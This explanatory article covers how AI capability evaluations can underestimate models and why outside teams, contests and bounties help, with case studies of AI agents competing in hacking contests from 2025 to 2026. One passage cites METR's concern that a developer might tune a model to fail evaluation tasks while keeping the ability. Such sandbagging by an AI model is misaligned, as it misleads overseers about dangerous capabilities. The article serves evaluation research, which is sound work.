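# Independent Teams, Competitions and Bounties as Checks on AI Capability Elicitation

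## Capability elicitation and why a second team is asked

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Testers do this with better instructions, tools, repeated attempts, more computing power or further training. It matters because AI companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and a low score can be a reason to release a model with few safeguards. But a low score may mean the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. One way to find out is to give the same model and tasks to someone else.

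### Model, harness and agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot run a program or open a web page. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model can produce a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the request and return the result. That software, called the harness or, by many researchers, the scaffold, also gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, and handles retries. An agent is a model running in a harness that lets it take many steps towards a goal.

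Suppose a tester gives a model a list of 3,000 invoices and asks for the total owed by customers in Lyon. The model has no tools, so it adds the amounts up in prose and gets the total wrong. A second tester gives the same model the same list and a tool that runs code. The model writes a few lines of code and gets the total right. The first tester would have reported that the model cannot add up invoices, even though it can when given a suitable tool. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, includes doing mental arithmetic instead of using code in its list of typical agent failures.

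For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test set-up.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Testers want to know a model's latent capability, which is what it could do under the best elicitation within a stated budget, whether or not anyone has yet shown it. A score is a lower bound on this capability, because a success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may be due to the harness, the prompt or the number of attempts.

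The size of this shortfall varies a good deal. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness was a plain loop of thinking and acting, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 points for GPT-5.5.

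The 28-point difference leaves out attempts that a software fault may have spoiled; if those count as failures, it falls to 14 points. The plain loop also had different tools from the two harnesses it was compared with, so the figure reflects both the tools and the loop's design. Starace's other result is probably more useful for planning a test. The three-role harness beat the plain loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, so a harness tuned on one company's model may do little for another's.

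Sometimes a model scores low because the grading is faulty. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point gain came from the repairs and how much from the harness, so the whole gain should not be attributed to elicitation.

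Scores can also be too high, in which case they are not a lower bound. A team that tunes its harness on the tasks it reports will overstate what the model can do on other tasks. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review of the British government AI testing institute's first year, recommends the usual remedy of tuning on one set of tasks and running the final test on another. METR also warns about tasks that a model has memorised and bugs that mark wrong answers as correct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training in order to measure them at a level that suits the purpose of the test. It warns that poor elicitation can hide abilities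 and that elicitation that overfits can make them look greater than they are.

### Headroom, and the budget it depends on

Headroom is the difference between the best score shown so far and the latent capability on the same tasks. It is defined only for a given budget. Suppose the best team has got a model to solve 40 tasks out of 100. Two engineers with a week and $1,000 could raise that to 50 at most, and a state laboratory with a year and its own computers could raise it to 80 at most. The headroom is then 10 tasks for the engineers and 40 for the laboratory.

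The idea only works if there is a limit on time and computing. A team with enough time could write the method for solving each task into the harness, and a team with enough computing could train the model until it was in effect a different one. The first is plausible. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models instead of human engineers wrote harnesses for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% across four benchmarks when it answered directly. The best of these harnesses brought it to 100% on BigToM, a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs that has an explicit shortcut ordinary code can exploit. A human-designed harness still did better on tasks that were harder to reduce to code. Whether to credit the 100% to the small model or to the program around it depends on what the budget allows a harness to contain.

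The budget has three parts.

- Money buys computing, and with it longer reasoning and more attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger allowances of text and repeated submissions, all in one simple harness. It presents the results as a conservative lower bound, since better harnesses and search methods could change them.
- Time matters because elicitation is slow manual work. METR aimed its guidelines at what a small, experienced team could do within a month. UK AISI sorts its own tests into tiers that run from a few days of automated testing to several weeks with experts, and it has low confidence that the quickest tier reaches a model's most advanced abilities.
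- Expertise is the hardest to put a number on. UK AISI adapts its effort to the person it worries about: more specialised elicitation where the concern is a motivated attacker with ample resources, and prompts that imitate a beginner where the concern is a beginner.

A tester can write down all three and still not know the headroom, because nobody observes latent capability directly.

### The evals gap

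That ignorance matters because important decisions depend on the scores. *The Evals Gap* (2024), an essay by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for safety, describes this dependence. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie decisions about release and safeguards to the results of evaluations ("evals"), and the EU's AI Act relies on them too. Apollo uses "evals gap" to mean the shortfall, in number and quality, between the evaluations that exist and those that rigorous safety statements would need. Other writers use the phrase more narrowly. *Frontier Lag*, for example, applies it to models that fail a bare test but succeed once they have tools and a harness.

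Elicitation is one part of the shortfall Apollo describes. Apollo writes that testers have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to put an upper bound on a model's abilities by testing it. The essay compares the problem with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer harmful questions. Developers look for jailbreaks before a release and presumably conclude that few remain, but users then find one within hours or days. The comparison illustrates well how more people and more hours can turn up what a smaller effort missed. It is weaker as evidence about abilities, because a jailbreak has to succeed only once, while an ability that matters in practice has to work with some regularity.

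UK AISI, a government institute, says outside testers can check a company's claims without the company's conflict of interest. It sees "immense and compound value" in several groups attacking the problem from different angles. It also concedes that its own methods still fall far short of the most that a well-motivated actor could achieve. The institute therefore serves as a second team for companies and, by its own account, could benefit from one too.

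Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that any safety evaluation rests on several assumptions, including adequate elicitation, and that many of these cannot yet be well justified. They conclude that regulators should require developers to state these assumptions openly and defend them.

### What a second team adds

METR's March 2024 guidelines turn that assumption into something others can check. Testers first do basic elicitation and then read through the failed runs. Some failures are spurious: a bug cut off the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds. Testers fix these or count the run as a success. Other failures look real, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and testers count them as failures if an honest effort on practice tasks has not fixed them. A third group involves trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task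 may worsen results on another, as with the mental arithmetic in the invoice example. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and do not expect another team to improve on it significantly. METR adds that, ideally, another team should then try to do so.

The declaration is modest because, as METR explains in a footnote, no tester can rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that brings a large gain within a week. METR also called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method. Its example protocol also adds a safety margin to the measured score, to cover gains that the developer might make before the next round of tests or that outsiders might make with a stolen model.

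A second team brings new ideas, but it also makes different errors, which may be just as useful. If one team's software drops the last paragraph of every task description, each failure looks like a weakness of the model, and the team can study its scores for weeks without suspecting the software. Another team that writes its own code will also make mistakes, but probably not the same one.

A developer also has less incentive than a contestant to elicit a model's full capability. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may have to delay the release and pay for new safeguards, so it has little commercial reason to look for the last few points of performance, whereas a contestant is paid by rank. METR mentions that a developer might even adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation by someone else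 makes this harder.

The value of a second team depends on how much it differs from the first. Anthropic notes that if several repeated trials fail because of the same limit in the test environment, such as too little memory, they are not independent and the result is unreliable. Likewise, if five teams download the same public harness with the same faulty browser tool, all five will fail the tasks that need a browser, and their agreement will look like strong evidence about the model. People who trained in the same place tend to use the same methods, and colleagues at one company also share its incentives. A check by a colleague is still better than none, as when a researcher at the company whose model had scored badly on CORE-Bench exposed the benchmark's faults.

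### Four ways to bring in other teams

In an open contest, an organiser publishes tasks and ranks the entrants, who usually choose their own model and harness. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue for this format because it depends less on any single team's assumptions. It collects many ideas cheaply, but entrants differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to say why one beat another.

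A prize with fixed resources removes some of that confusion. The organiser gives every team the same allowance of computing or time, and sometimes the same model, so that differences in score reflect the teams' skill more than their wealth. However, the result holds only for that allowance, and a method that needs ten times the computing can't be entered.

A bounty pays anyone who delivers a result that meets published criteria, regardless of how they would have ranked against others. Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties" as a cheap way to keep track of new abilities, although their own event awarded its money as contest prizes. An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret because the model may be unable to do the task, or the people who could have shown that it can may have had better-paid work.

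In an outside re-test, another group runs the same tasks to see whether a developer's published figure holds. The change can be large, as when Google's Project Zero raised the success rate on one of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100%. However, re-testers tend to pick figures that look too low, and failed attempts to beat a score make less interesting papers. The published cases are therefore better evidence of how large an underestimate can be than of how common underestimates are.

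### Four questions to ask of every case

The American standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. Two teams seldom test under the same conditions, and four questions help to interpret a difference between their scores.

- Did the teams have the same model? A shared product name is not enough. UK AISI asks developers for a "Helpful Only" version alongside the one that the public will get, for the power to switch safeguards off, and for access to further training. If one team has these and another meets refusals, the difference in their scores partly measures the safeguards.
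- Did they face the same tasks, with the same marking? The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants the scoring to be comparable in every case, but it lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find a model's best performance. It also matters whether a team had seen the tasks while it was tuning its harness.
- Did they have the same resources? In Petrov and Volkov's first contest one entrant had put about 500 hours of development into its harness and another 17. Computing bills and the number of attempts belong under this question too, and so does the skill of the people.
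- How independent were they? Harness, training and employer all count, and so does what the teams told each other. UK AISI wants developers to share their elicitation techniques and internal results with outside testers. That should raise the outsiders' scores, and it also makes it likelier that they will miss whatever the developer missed.

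## AI agents against human hackers: the two Palisade contests of March 2025

Petrov and Volkov tried out the open contest twice in March 2025. They work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI systems, and held both events on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. AI agents and human teams worked on the same challenges and appeared on the same scoreboard. In the first contest, AI vs. Humans, most agents solved nearly every challenge. In the second, Cyber Apocalypse, one agent solved about a third of the challenges and no other agent solved more than five.

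### The capture-the-flag format

Both events were capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. Solving a challenge reveals a secret string, the flag, which the team submits to score. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, classes both as "Jeopardy" contests, in which the organiser sets separate challenges in several categories and teams take them in any order. In the main alternative, attack and defence, each team has to protect its own computer services while breaking into those of its rivals.

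A cryptography challenge might consist of an encrypted message and the faulty script that produced it. The player finds the fault, decrypts the message and reads the flag. In reverse engineering, the player gets a compiled program without its source code and has to work out, say, which password it will accept. A player can usually solve both kinds on a single computer with the downloaded files. But in a web challenge, the vulnerable site and the flag are on the organiser's server, so the player has to probe and attack it from outside.

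The format suits elicitation for several reasons. A program can check a flag instantly, which avoids the kind of grading dispute that arose over CORE-Bench. Human teams supply a comparison at no extra cost. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), which describes the company's own entries, adds that the challenges are new, so a model can't have seen the answers in training, and that a few days is too little time to improve the model. But a flag proves only that the team found the answer, not how many attempts the agent made or whether a person helped.

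| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 14–16 March (48 hours) | 21–26 March (five days) |
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 |
| Challenges solved, by agent | 19, 19, 19, 19, 18, 14, 14 | 20, 5, 3, 2 |
| Best agent's final place | 20th | 859th |
| Among registered teams | top 5% | top 10% |
| Among teams with at least one solve | top 13% | top 21% |

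### AI vs. Humans

The 20 challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, and CTFtime lists their difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium". SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, later called them "easy-tier". Palisade chose challenges that an agent could solve locally, so that a team with a simple harness could take part. Human and AI teams competed for the same $7,500 in prizes.

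Sources differ on the number of AI teams. Petrov and Volkov list seven, four of them with 19 solves. *AI vs Human* (2025), by the host, Hack The Box, lists eight, five with 19 solves and a sixth with 18. Anthropic also counts eight. The accounts would agree if Petrov and Volkov had left out one team with 19 solves, but neither they nor Hack The Box explain the difference. The table follows Petrov and Volkov, though the choice hardly matters because most agents finished one challenge short of a perfect score on either count.

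All of the AI teams missed the same challenge. It was also the hardest for people, and according to Anthropic only about 14% of the human teams solved it. Hack The Box suggests that the challenge may have required reading a program's memory while it was running, or undoing heavy obfuscation (deliberate scrambling of code). Neither explanation is confirmed, and the first would apply only if the agents could not run code, but at least one of the leading agents had a harness that let the model execute commands. The agents may share a blind spot, but the low human solve rate makes it more likely that the challenge was simply difficult. Together the agents solved 19 challenges, so pooling their solutions would have added nothing to the best single score.

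The best agent was CAI (Cybersecurity AI), from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics. Hack The Box puts it in 20th place, which is in the top 5.0% of the 403 registered teams, but most of those teams never solved anything. Anthropic, using data from Petrov and Volkov, gives a field of 161, presumably the teams with at least one solve, which puts 20th place in the top 12.4%. CAI's developers later gave its final place as 21st, or the top 13.0% of that field. "Top 5%" and "top 13%" therefore describe the same result, but the second is more informative because a team that registered and never submitted a flag provides no evidence of human skill. The 161 teams were still a mixture of professionals, students and people who were merely curious.

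The final ranking also reflects how easy the challenges were. Hack The Box reports that 19 of about 150 active human teams solved all 20, so a team with 19 solves could place no higher than 20th. CAI took that place because it was the fastest team with 19. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), the developers' own paper, reports that the agent found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. Anthropic's entry started 32 minutes late because the researcher running it was moving into a new flat. Anthropic calculates that it would otherwise have finished first among the AI teams. The order of the tied agents is therefore a poor guide to which team had elicited more from a model.

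The agents kept up with good human players on speed. Anthropic reports that Claude was level with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes, although several copies of Claude were working on different challenges at once. According to *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, The Decoder's news report on Petrov and Volkov's paper, leading human players credited their results to years of CTF experience and familiarity with common techniques. That experience could set them apart on only a few of the contest's problems, since the agents solved the rest.

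### Cyber Apocalypse

A week later Petrov and Volkov added an AI track to a much larger contest Hack The Box was holding for human players. CTFtime lists prizes worth more than $95,000 and a limit of 20 players per team. The contest had 62 challenges in 11 categories, compared with two categories in the earlier contest. Some challenges had more than one flag, for a total of 77. Four agents entered. CAI solved 20 challenges, and the others solved 5, 3 and 2.

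CAI finished 859th of 8,129 registered teams, which puts it in the top 10.6%, reported by Petrov and Volkov as the top 10%. Their other figure, the top 21%, again counts only teams with at least one solve. That implies there were about 4,100 such teams, so roughly half the registered teams had no score.

Petrov and Volkov attribute the low scores mainly to the harnesses. About two thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with an external machine, but Palisade had built its own harnesses for challenges that run locally. A model that can't reach the server can't solve the challenge, whatever its skill at web security. Without CAI, which solved 20 of the 62 challenges, the best AI score would have been 5, and readers might have wrongly concluded that AI was still poor at this level of hacking.

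The need for external machines probably explains only part of the drop. If two thirds of the challenges needed one, about 21 did not, and the three weaker agents solved at most 5, 3 and 2 of those. In the first contest, every agent solved at least 14 of 20 local challenges. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as harder problems, unfamiliar categories or less effort by the teams. The published scores don't separate these causes.

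CAI's own score is an underestimate as well. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran it for three hours in each contest and then switched it off. This barely affected its score in AI vs. Humans, where it had already solved 19 of the 20 challenges. But Cyber Apocalypse lasted five days, so CAI ran for only 2.5% of it. It was in 22nd place with 30 flags when it stopped, and fell to 859th as the human teams kept playing. The developers describe such stops as planned pauses in a later paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025).

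CAI's rank of 859th compares three hours of machine time with up to five days of human work, so its rank of 22nd at the three-hour mark is the fairer comparison of speed. Neither rank measures how many challenges CAI could have solved if its developers had kept it running, which is what an elicitation test is meant to find. Scaling its three-hour score up to five days would be a mistake, because agents tend to solve the easy challenges first. In a June 2025 contest, for example, Claude solved 13 challenges within an hour and only two more over the next two days.

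It is also unclear how much human help affected the results. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call CAI's set-up in the first contest "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. Their harness lets an operator interrupt and redirect the agent at any time, and they report that well-timed human advice noticeably raises success rates on their own benchmarks. They don't claim that such advice decided any challenge in the contest, but a few hints on hard problems could matter a good deal when the leading agents finish with equal scores.

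### Effort and recruitment

CAI took about 500 hours to develop. The team Imperturbable spent 17 hours on its entry, mostly improving prompts for two existing harnesses: EnIGMA, which researchers had built for hacking challenges, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A team that starts from a good public harness benefits from much of the elicitation work already done on it. The 17 hours don't include the work other people had put into the two harnesses, so the difference in effort between the entries is smaller than it looks.

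The AI vs. Humans results make it hard to tell how much the extra 483 hours of work on CAI helped, because five of the seven agents solved 18 or 19 challenges. Cyber Apocalypse left more room for scores to differ, and there CAI, which its developers had upgraded between the two events, solved four times as many challenges as the next agent. This fits the idea that a quick effort is enough for easy tasks and that harder ones benefit from a specialised harness. However, the evidence comes from a single agent, and the teams differed in their models as well as their hours.

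Palisade had trouble finding AI entrants. AI vs. Humans had hundreds of registered human teams but fewer than ten AI teams. Palisade invited nine start-ups, none of which accepted, and several of the competing agents were Palisade's own. The start-ups may have seen little to gain, because the prizes were small and a company that sells a hacking agent could embarrass itself by losing publicly to amateurs. Their absence matters because the main promise of such contests is to collect ideas from many unconnected teams.

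### The one-hour time horizon

With thousands of human teams on the scoreboard, Petrov and Volkov could also express the agents' ability in human working time. They used a method developed by METR. The analyst estimates how long people take on each task, records whether the AI solves it, and fits a curve to the results. The usual curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the AI's chance of success and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because a task with t = h gives a chance of exactly one half. As an illustration, take a horizon of 78 minutes and β = 1. The AI would then solve three quarters of the tasks that take people 26 minutes, and a quarter of those that take them just under four hours.

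The Decoder describes the chart for Cyber Apocalypse, which shows each challenge as a dot, placed by the median solving time among the top 1% of human teams and coloured by whether AI solved it. The fitted curve crosses 50% at 1.3 hours. Petrov and Volkov write that agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take a median CTF participant an hour or less.

"Reliably" is too strong if it refers to a 50% horizon, at which the AI fails half the time. The 50% is the share of different challenges of similar length that the AI solves, not its success rate over repeated runs on the same challenge. The same set of solved challenges also gives a longer horizon when the analyst measures it against ordinary players instead of the best teams, because ordinary players usually take longer to solve the same problem.

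The recorded human times may understate or overstate the work involved. A team could have up to 20 members, so one recorded hour may represent several hours of work. A team may also leave a challenge for days while it works on others or sleeps. The CAI paper gives an extreme example from Hack The Box's regular exercises, which were not part of the two contests. The fastest recorded human solution to one "very easy" challenge took more than 55 hours, while CAI's took 60 seconds. A very easy challenge does not take 55 hours of work, so most of the recorded time must have been spent on something else.

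The errors on the AI side mainly understate what the agents could do. An agent's failure lowers the curve even if its harness couldn't connect to a server or its owners had switched it off. "About an hour" is therefore best read as a rough estimate of what the entrants achieved in March 2025, and the models they used could probably have done better.

### The case for elicitation bounties

Petrov and Volkov's case for elicitation bounties starts from earlier in-house results that had turned out far too low. They suggest that existing CTFs host AI tracks, which would involve outsiders and save the cost of writing challenges and recruiting human players. Governments would get results that policymakers understand more easily than a benchmark percentage. They present this as a complement to in-house testing, not a replacement.

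The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, supports the argument's starting point. It notes that third parties have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal greater hacking abilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured. Cyber Apocalypse is a small example of how this can happen, as an outside team's agent far outscored the organiser's own.

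But the two contests can't show that a crowd elicits more from a given model than an in-house team does, because the teams chose their own models, and that choice can make a large difference. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran seven models in one simple harness on 23 hacking challenges, the number solved ranged from 8 for a small open model to 19 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gap of 11 is wider than the gap of 5 between the best and worst agents in AI vs. Humans. A team could have ranked higher just by picking a better model.

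Whether teams should be free to choose their own models depends on what the organiser wants to know. A government asking how well freely available AI can hack doesn't need to fix the model, because an attacker would also pick the best one. A developer deciding whether its new model is safe to release needs results for that model, so its bounty would have to name the model and give every team the same access to it.

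Independence was also limited, because several agents came from Palisade. Their high scores are still valid, since a captured flag counts regardless of who built the agent, but a challenge that all of them missed is closer to one team's failure than to several. AI vs. Humans was also saturated. Because agents solved almost every challenge, the results establish a minimum for what agents could do but give little information about their upper limit, which also makes it harder to estimate headroom from such scores.

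The claim that the contest was cheap holds for the organiser. CAI won $750 for finishing first among the AI teams, or $1.50 for each of the 500 hours spent developing it. Its developers' own paper values human security work at about $48.54 an hour, and at that rate those hours would have cost roughly $24,000. The harness had other uses, and Alias Robotics, which later sold a subscription to a hacking model that works with it, also gained publicity. The organiser therefore got expensive work cheaply because somebody had already paid for it. A bounty on a less marketable ability, or one that required a new harness from scratch, might attract no entrants at this price. The nine start-ups that stayed away are some evidence for this.

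Borrowing existing CTFs has become harder since then. In 2026 OtterSec, a security firm that sponsors such contests, complained in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI now solves most Jeopardy challenges at the first attempt and that contests have become "pay-to-win". The firm said it would sponsor fewer of them and put $100,000 into keeping CTFs competitive. CAI's developers, who have a product to promote, also argue that the Jeopardy format no longer measures security skill, and they recommend attack and defence instead. The rules of a 2026 contest on Hack The Box, which hosted both Palisade events, put fully autonomous solving outside the aims of the competition and let the organiser review teams for signs of it. An elicitation bounty today would need harder challenges than those of March 2025 and a host that still welcomes agents.

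## Hacking contests since 2025: NeuroGrid, Codegate and Claude's entries

Palisade struggled to recruit AI teams in March 2025, but eight months later 156 registered for NeuroGrid, another contest on Hack The Box. Agents have also entered contests meant for people, sometimes steered by a researcher and sometimes unattended. A higher placing than the previous year's can come from better elicitation or from a newer model. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model in several harnesses, or several models in one harness, on the same challenges, which none of the organisers arranged. The evidence on elicitation therefore comes from changes a team made during its own entry and from differences among AI teams in the same contest.

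### Claude's seven contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025, including AI vs. Humans. It entered quietly and reported the results in August. Outsiders wrote and scored the tasks, which gives a developer less room to make its model look good than an in-house test does, but Anthropic still chose the contests and decided whether to publish. The report includes two contests in which Claude solved nothing, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have published only the good results.

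| Contest (2025) | Type | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier, February | Network defence | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF, March | CTF, beginner to expert | 297th of 10,460; 32 of 41 challenges |
| AI vs. Humans, March | CTF | 30th of 161; 19 of 20 |
| CCDC Western regional, March | Network defence | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | CTF, very hard | No solves |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | CTF, very hard | No solves |
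| Airbnb, June | CTF, invited technology companies | 39th of about 180; 15 of 30 |

In the two Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) events, student teams keep a network of computers running while the organisers' own hackers attack it. Claude's rankings there are somewhat inflated, because the attackers went easier on it than on the students in the first event, and in the second it didn't have to defend physical devices such as security cameras.

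picoCTF gives the clearest view of elicitation. For part of the contest, a researcher typed the challenges into Anthropic's chat website and discussed them with Claude, and the score rose most slowly in those periods. It rose much faster when Claude could work in Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hacking tools. The comparison is rough, because the challenges left to solve also changed as the contest went on. But ten days is too short to train a better model, so the tools are the likelier cause.

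The defence contests exposed faults in the harness. In the first, the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. In the second, better tools helped Claude manage a network of many machines, but one server showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish, drawn in text, filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The harness then passed a summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record that it was trying to log in. METR would probably call this a spurious failure, since a few lines of code to cut off long output might have fixed it. A tester who saw only the score could have attributed the failure to poor networking skills.

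The two scores of zero are harder to interpret, because about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing and a zero doesn't show how close Claude came. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of that year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the humans and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. Some of the difference may reflect a few months of model progress, but the developer, the harness and the contest had all changed too. To find out how much was progress, someone would have to run the Claude of April 2025 in Palisade's harness on the same challenges.

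### NeuroGrid

NeuroGrid ran for 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges across nine fields and four difficulty levels. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, a briefing for security managers, compares AI-assisted teams with human-only teams and calls the event the largest controlled comparison of its kind. The comparison was not strictly controlled, because the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI.

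| | AI-assisted teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one challenge | 87 | 441 |
| Average share of challenges solved, among teams with a solve | 27% | 16% |
| Best team's total | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Hack The Box reported that AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate over the whole field, and 1.69 times among the top 5%. It calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, and 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI teams' average solve rate of 22.5% is only about 2.1 times the human average of 10.5%.

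Teams that solved nothing also affect the comparison. They made up 517 of the 958 human teams but only 33 of the 120 AI-assisted ones. Among teams with at least one solve, the average rates of 27% and 16% give a ratio of about 1.7. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, its figure for the top 5% compares about six AI teams with about 48 human ones, and one or two strong entries could have shifted the result.

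The best human team's total was 36 and the best AI team's was 32, but there were 958 human teams and only 120 AI teams. A larger group is more likely to include an exceptional team, so the best human team would probably have come out ahead even if the two groups had been equally good.

These figures measure the combined performance of the agents and the people who supervised them and could step in. It is unclear how much those people did. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose agent CAI won the AI field by their account, describe the event as a test of autonomous hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that one of the top NeuroGrid teams ran its agent on another set of challenges at the researchers' request. The team said it had simply told the agent to "solve the challenge". At least one leading agent could therefore work with very little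 guidance, but this doesn't show how much it received during NeuroGrid.

The differences among the AI teams are more useful for studying elicitation than their lead over humans. Given the same challenges and 72 hours, one AI-assisted team solved 32 challenges, while 33 others solved none. Most of them could probably have used similar commercial models, so harnesses, effort and human skill must explain a good part of the difference, although some of the 33 may have made one attempt and left. Hack The Box also concludes that the benefits of AI depend on how well people direct the agents and check their output. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells security training, but the spread of scores supports it.

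All the AI-assisted teams missed the same three challenges. Together they solved 33, only one more than the best of them solved alone. The human team with a perfect score did solve those three. They may have been too hard for the models of late 2025, or the AI-assisted teams may have overlooked the same things. Only new attempts with the same models could show which.

Hack The Box also sees signs of an AI ceiling in the results by difficulty level. The AI teams' advantage ratio rose from 2.40 on very easy challenges to 3.89 on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones. The company attributes the fall to a lack of creativity. However, few teams solve the hard challenges, so a handful of solves can change the ratio substantially, and the AI-assisted teams still did nearly three times as well on them. The ratio also varied by field, from 1.68 in forensics (reconstructing what happened on a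 computer) to 5.15 in secure coding.

Running time seems to have mattered too. CAI's developers report 15 solves in its first hour. If CAI was the AI team with 32 solves, as their account implies, it made more than half of them after that. They also write that a rival, which had started 15 hours late, stopped after 18.5 hours, just when the remaining challenges began to need long runs and more than one model. The developers are a winning team explaining a competitor's result, so their account deserves some caution. If they are right, more time would have raised the rival's score without any change in the model.

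The figures on speed are less consistent. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams solved challenges about four times as fast as human teams among the top 5%, and 43% faster across the whole field. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower across the whole field, possibly because it used averages rather than Hack The Box's medians.

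### Agents without a human in control

Other contests come closer to testing an agent alone. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent won a contest at Florida State University in November 2025 with 215 points, against 205 for the best human team. The field was much smaller than NeuroGrid's, with only 22 teams solving anything. The agent used a general-purpose model and ready-made tools. The paper credits the win to the agent's speed and its systematic retrying of failed attacks. A tester who allowed only one attempt per challenge would have missed the advantage of retrying.

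A developer without security training got a similar result with even less preparation. The conference talk *How I (my bots) went from developer to hacker in 2 hours* (Yamog, 2026) describes how he set his coding agents to work on a contest two hours before it closed in February 2026. They went from zero to fifth place before time ran out, and the talk's summary gives their final place as first. He had built the agents for one of the challenges and then reused them on the rest, so most of the result needed no specialised hacking harness. Such a harness might still have helped, especially on harder challenges.

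Claw-Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* reports that a team of AI agents ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362 teams. Claw-Stack credits how its agents coordinated, but a scoreboard position can't support that claim about elicitation, because a single agent with the same model might have solved nearly as many. Like the other two results, this one is self-reported, and people whose agents do badly have less reason to write about it.

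An agent faced stronger opponents at Codegate 2026, a contest held in Seoul in July. The organizer, the Codegate Security Forum, had developed an "AI hacker" with the university KAIST. 정 (2026), in *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*, announced that the agent would work on the same problems as the human finalists in a 24-hour final decided by captured flags. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes the agent as autonomous and as a special guest, so it presumably didn't have to qualify.

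*해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that the agent finished 18th in the general division, the team competition open to all ages. That is near the bottom of the table, but the field was small and strong. The 20 teams in the final had qualified through online rounds that drew 3,333 people from 88 countries, according to *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026). Finishing 18th there may take more skill than finishing in the top 20 of an open contest.

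김 (2026) reported in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* that the agent had ranked as high as seventh during the first day. Claude had fallen in the rankings in the same way at Airbnb, as had CAI at Cyber Apocalypse after its developers switched it off. Such a fall can therefore result from a limit of the agent or a decision by its owners.

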